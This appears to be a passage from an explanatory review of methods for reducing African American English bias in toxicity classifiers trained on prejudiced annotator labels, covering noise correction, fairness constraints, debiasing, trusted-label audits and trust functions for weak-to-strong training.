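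| | Founta: ordinary | Founta: with adversary | Davidson: ordinary | Davidson: with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic AAE tweets called abusive or offensive | 20.9% | 17.7% | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| New tweets called abusive or offensive | 16.4% | 14.3% | 23.7% | 24.3% |
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 80.3% | 91.9% | 90.7% |

The method helped a little on the Founta set and not at all on the Davidson set. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test set toxic. Only 49 were not labelled toxic, so the rise from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two tweets. But the method brought no improvement on the 20,000 new tweets either, so the small sample can't fully explain the result. If the training tweets were similar, the student had almost no examples of harmless AAE to learn from.

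The network never fully stopped encoding dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most about 10 points, and further training ruined the toxicity predictions. The paper gives no false-positive rates for other tweets, so the effect on the bias gap is unknown. It also tested only one small network. Dialect might be harder to remove from a larger network, which has more ways to represent it, but that is a guess.

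### Correcting each group's labels separately

Suppose a developer knows that annotators flag a share ε⁻ of a group's harmless posts and miss a share ε⁺ of its toxic ones. Wang and colleagues adapt a standard noise correction to use separate rates for each group. If T is the student's loss when the right answer is "toxic", and H is its loss when the right answer is "harmless", the corrected losses are

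for a post labelled "toxic": [(1 − ε⁻)T − ε⁺H] ÷ (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)

for a post labelled "harmless": [(1 − ε⁺)H − ε⁻T] ÷ (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)

With ε⁻ = 40% and ε⁺ = 30% for AAE, a "toxic" label costs 2T − H and a "harmless" label costs (7H − 4T)/3. Annotators label 40% of harmless AAE posts "toxic" and 60% "harmless", so the average cost is

0.4 × (2T − H) + 0.6 × (7H − 4T)/3 = H

This is the loss the student would have if every label were right. The correction works even when annotators mislabel most of a group's harmless posts, as long as ε⁺ and ε⁻ sum to less than 1. As the sum approaches 1, the division increasingly magnifies chance fluctuations in the labels. If annotators flag all harmless AAE posts, no correction is possible.

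Wang and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to five datasets and training simple linear classifiers. They measured the largest difference between groups in true-positive or false-positive rates. On census incomes, the correction reduced that difference from 8.4 points to 1.5 and raised accuracy from 76.1% to 81.2%. When they had to estimate the error rates from the noisy labels, the difference was 1.4 points but accuracy was only 76.0%. On a dataset of just 1,000 loan applicants, the correction raised the difference from 2.7 points to 11.8.

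Their estimates come from a classifier trained on the noisy labels, which flags labels that conflict with its confident predictions. If that classifier has learned the annotators' prejudice, it will flag few of the biased labels. Reliable rates for real annotators would require trusted labels for each group. The experiments did not vary the size of the student model.

### When a fairness constraint recovers the right answers

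A constraint on the student's error rates can be applied without knowing the annotators' error rates. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that training on biased labels under the right constraint can produce the best possible classifier. Their examples are loans and hiring, where prejudice denies people a favourable label. For toxicity, the favourable label is "harmless", so the constraint, called equal opportunity, requires the student to clear the same share of posts labelled "harmless" in both groups.

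Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are in AAE, and 80% of the posts in each group are harmless. Annotators label a random 70% of the harmless AAE posts "harmful" and label everything else correctly. Of the 800 harmless AAE posts, 240 are then labelled "harmless" and 560 are mislabelled.

| Student | Disagreements with AAE labels | Disagreements with other labels | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
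| Flags all AAE posts, otherwise correct | 240 | 0 | No |
| Flags every post | 240 | 7,200 | Yes |
| Correct on every post | 560 | 0 | Yes |

The biased student, which flags all posts in African American English, fits the labels best unless the constraint is applied. The constraint would force that student to flag every other post too, and it would then fit the labels far worse than a student that answers correctly.

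This works because the 240 posts are a random sample of the 800 harmless AAE posts, so the student's error rate on them should be close to its error rate on all 800. If annotators instead flag exactly the AAE posts that contain a certain word, a student can copy all their mistakes and still meet the constraint by clearing the 240 harmless posts they left unflagged.

The theorem has other conditions. The groups must have equal shares of harmless posts and be equally predictable, the student needs unlimited data, and annotators must not mislabel toxic AAE posts as harmless. If the dataset samples all posts equally, the remaining condition is

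(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

where r is the share of posts in AAE, η is the error rate of the best possible classifier, and ν is the share of harmless AAE posts that annotators flag. With η = 10%, the condition holds for any ν below 100% if a tenth of posts are in AAE. If half are, ν must be below about 89%.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proved that the theorem's conditions on noise and group size are necessary as well as sufficient. It also extended the result to cases where some posts are less predictable than others, and to any set of classifiers whose most accurate member is fair and robust.

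The wrong constraint can rule out a correct student. If the student must also flag equal shares of the posts labelled "toxic", the correct student in the example fails, because it flags all such posts outside AAE but only 26% of those in AAE. Constraints can also work badly when labels are wrong in both directions. Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's labels in the census data and required equal true-positive rates for men and women. The false-positive rate rose from 53% to 78% for women and from 47% to 84% for men, whose labels were all correct.

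They also derived a formula for the gap that remains when a student has equal error rates on the biased labels:

true gap = (share flagged of posts labelled "toxic" − share flagged of posts labelled "harmless") × difference in ε⁻

Suppose annotators flag 40% of harmless AAE posts as toxic and 5% of other harmless posts. A student that flags 70% of posts labelled "toxic" and 30% of those labelled "harmless" will flag harmless AAE posts 14 percentage points more often than other harmless posts. If the student fits the labels better, flagging 90% and 10%, the gap doubles to 28 points. The paper therefore warns that more accurate models reinforce the bias. However, the proof assumes that the student treats a mislabelled post like any other post with the same label. This holds if the student can recognise which posts annotators tend to mislabel, but not if errors are random within a group, as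 in Blum and Stangl's theorem.

A stronger student may therefore benefit less from a constraint if it can find a pattern in errors that look random to a weaker student. No experiment here has tested this. The fairness penalty that Pawelczyk and colleagues used worked similarly for students of up to 6.9 billion parameters, but they tested it on records of people's incomes rather than on prejudiced judgements.

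### Automatic debiasing compared with new labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* tested several automatic methods on about 86,000 tweets from the Founta dataset. The student was always RoBERTa-large.

One method trains the student together with a simple model that uses only suspect features, such as swear words or the tweet's estimated dialect. The simple model accounts for what those features predict, so the student gains less from using them. The developer discards the simple model after training. The other methods keep a third of the training tweets. AFLite removes tweets whose labels simple classifiers predict easily, while DataMaps selects tweets by how confidently and consistently a model predicted their labels during training.

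The first three results columns show the share of tweets flagged among those that annotators had labelled non-toxic. The last column shows how much more often the student flagged tweets by African American authors than tweets by white authors, based on self-reported race.

| Training | With identity terms | With swear words | In AAE | Difference between authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
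| Simple model of swear words | 14.0% | 43.7% | – | – |
| Simple model of swear words, slurs and identity terms | 11.2% | 44.6% | – | – |
| Simple model of dialect | – | – | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Random third of the tweets | 9.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% | 5.0 points |
| AFLite | 11.3% | 68.0% | 16.8% | 4.3 points |
| DataMaps, ambiguous tweets | 7.4% | 64.4% | 16.0% | 5.4 points |
| DataMaps, hard tweets | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
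| DataMaps, easy tweets | 5.9% | 60.3% | 19.5% | 7.8 points |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | – | – | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

The simple models of suspect words greatly reduced false positives on swearing, but not on identity terms. They also lowered the overall F1 score from 92.3 to about 86. The simple model of dialect had almost no effect. Training on hard tweets helped with identity terms and African American English but left the difference between authors unchanged.

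Weakening a correlation in the data did not reliably weaken it in the student. The easy tweets had a stronger link between identity terms and toxicity labels than the full set, yet the student trained on them produced the fewest false positives on identity terms, though it also performed worst on AAE.

Researchers developed these methods for tasks in which most labels are right and the student learns to predict them from a shortcut. If the labels are wrong, removing shortcuts does not correct them.

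To relabel the tweets, the researchers used GPT-3 to rewrite those in African American English (AAE) in white-aligned English. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, the researchers changed the label. They changed 954 of 8,260 toxic AAE labels (12%), which removed about a third of the difference between authors. The F1 score fell slightly, to 91.6, but the test labels contain the same bias, so some of the fall may come from counting correct predictions as errors.

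Three of the researchers checked 50 changed labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. The rewriting sometimes removed swearing along with the dialect, which may be why some of the labels changed. The researchers advise against using the method in practice and recommend recruiting African American English speakers or experts as annotators. Telling annotators a tweet's dialect, or collecting labels from members of the affected group, would also change the labels directly.

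The study used only one size of student, so it can't show whether relabelling works better for larger students. A student that fits its labels more closely should learn more of the corrections, but also more of any errors that remain.

### How many trusted labels reveal a 10-point gap?

Trusted labels come from people whose judgement the developer accepts as the target. A fairly small number can show whether a student is biased. Suppose it flags 20% of harmless AAE posts and 10% of other harmless posts. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the number of harmless posts needed from each group is about

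(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 0.1² = 196

If 80% of posts are harmless, people have to label about 245 posts from each group, or 490 in total. A 5-point gap (15% against 10%) requires about 680 harmless posts from each group. These numbers depend on the rates, not on the student's size.

Finding the posts may be harder than labelling them. If AAE makes up 1% of posts, a random sample would need about 24,500 posts to include 245 in AAE. A dialect detector would find them faster but would over-select posts with vocabulary it recognises. Labellers who share the student's bias can also hide the gap, because harmless AAE posts that both call "toxic" drop out of the calculation.

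### Learning when to believe the supervisor

Trusted labels can also help a developer choose which of the supervisor's answers to train on. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from a weak model's internal state at the end of each answer, whether the answer was right. They trained this network, the trust function, on questions with known answers. They then used it to rate the weak model's answers to new questions and trained stronger students only on the highest-rated ones.

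The table shows average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The supervisor in each family was its smallest model, with an accuracy of 52.6% for Qwen3 and 43.1% for OLMo2. All three kinds of training used the same number of examples.

| Student | Before training | Randomly chosen weak answers | Most trusted weak answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 69.1% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
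| Qwen3, 4 billion | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 77.3% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Training on trusted answers was nearly as good as training on correct ones. Its advantage over random selection grew with student size in OLMo2 but stayed at 1 to 1.5 points in the Qwen3 students. In chess puzzles, the smallest OLMo2 student gained 99% as much from trusted answers as from correct ones, but the largest gained only 76% as much.

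A trust function needs more trusted labels than an audit does. In chess, its AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The labels can come from a different set of questions, but the function performed worse when the task format changed.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test group bias. They warn that the method could amplify biases in the weak model's internal representations, and they leave open whether it favours or suppresses particular demographic viewpoints. If prejudiced annotators produce the labels used to train the trust function, it will learn to rate prejudiced answers as trustworthy.

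Even a perfect trust function only discards wrong labels and does not replace them. If the supervisor flags 60% of harmless AAE posts, the remaining 40% can still teach the student that such posts are harmless. If the supervisor flags all of them, the filter removes every harmless AAE post. AAE then appears only in toxic posts in the student's training data, much as "gay" appeared mostly in toxic comments in the training data for Dixon and colleagues' classifiers. With only two possible labels, a developer could reverse the distrusted ones instead, but the researchers did not try this.

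### Relying on the student's confidence

Without group information or trusted labels, a developer can still retrain a student on its own answers. If the next round teaches the student its most common answer for each kind of post, errors it made less than half the time disappear, while errors it made more often than that now occur every time. The same thing happens when a student turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers. A confidence threshold doesn't keep biased errors from spreading this way if the student is confident in them. Burns and colleagues' confidence loss carries the same risk, since it strengthens whichever answer the student already favours.

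*The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) found a similar pattern in image and text classification when models learned from a few correct labels and many of their own predictions. The extra training tended to raise accuracy more for groups on which a model was already accurate, and it sometimes lowered accuracy for groups on which the model had been poor.

Relying on the student's confident answers helps when most of them are right, as in the photograph experiments of *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*. But in a 2020 study by Nam and colleagues, which the paper cites, the loss function used in those experiments amplified bias on correctly labelled data with a misleading pattern.

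A trust function selects training labels better than the supervisor's own confidence does. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the largest Qwen3 student on the answers in which the weak model was most confident, it scored 85.7% on the multiple-choice questions, slightly below the 86.0% it scored with randomly selected answers. In chess, the student solved 37.5% of puzzles when trained on the most confident answers, 38.1% when trained on random ones and 44.1% when trained on those the trust function selected.

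Of the remedies, the confidence loss has the clearest evidence of working better in larger students, at least for accuracy on language questions. It would also correct dialect bias better in larger students only if they were more likely to start out with the right answer about harmless AAE posts, and Hofmann and colleagues' results on covert prejudice give little reason to assume they are.
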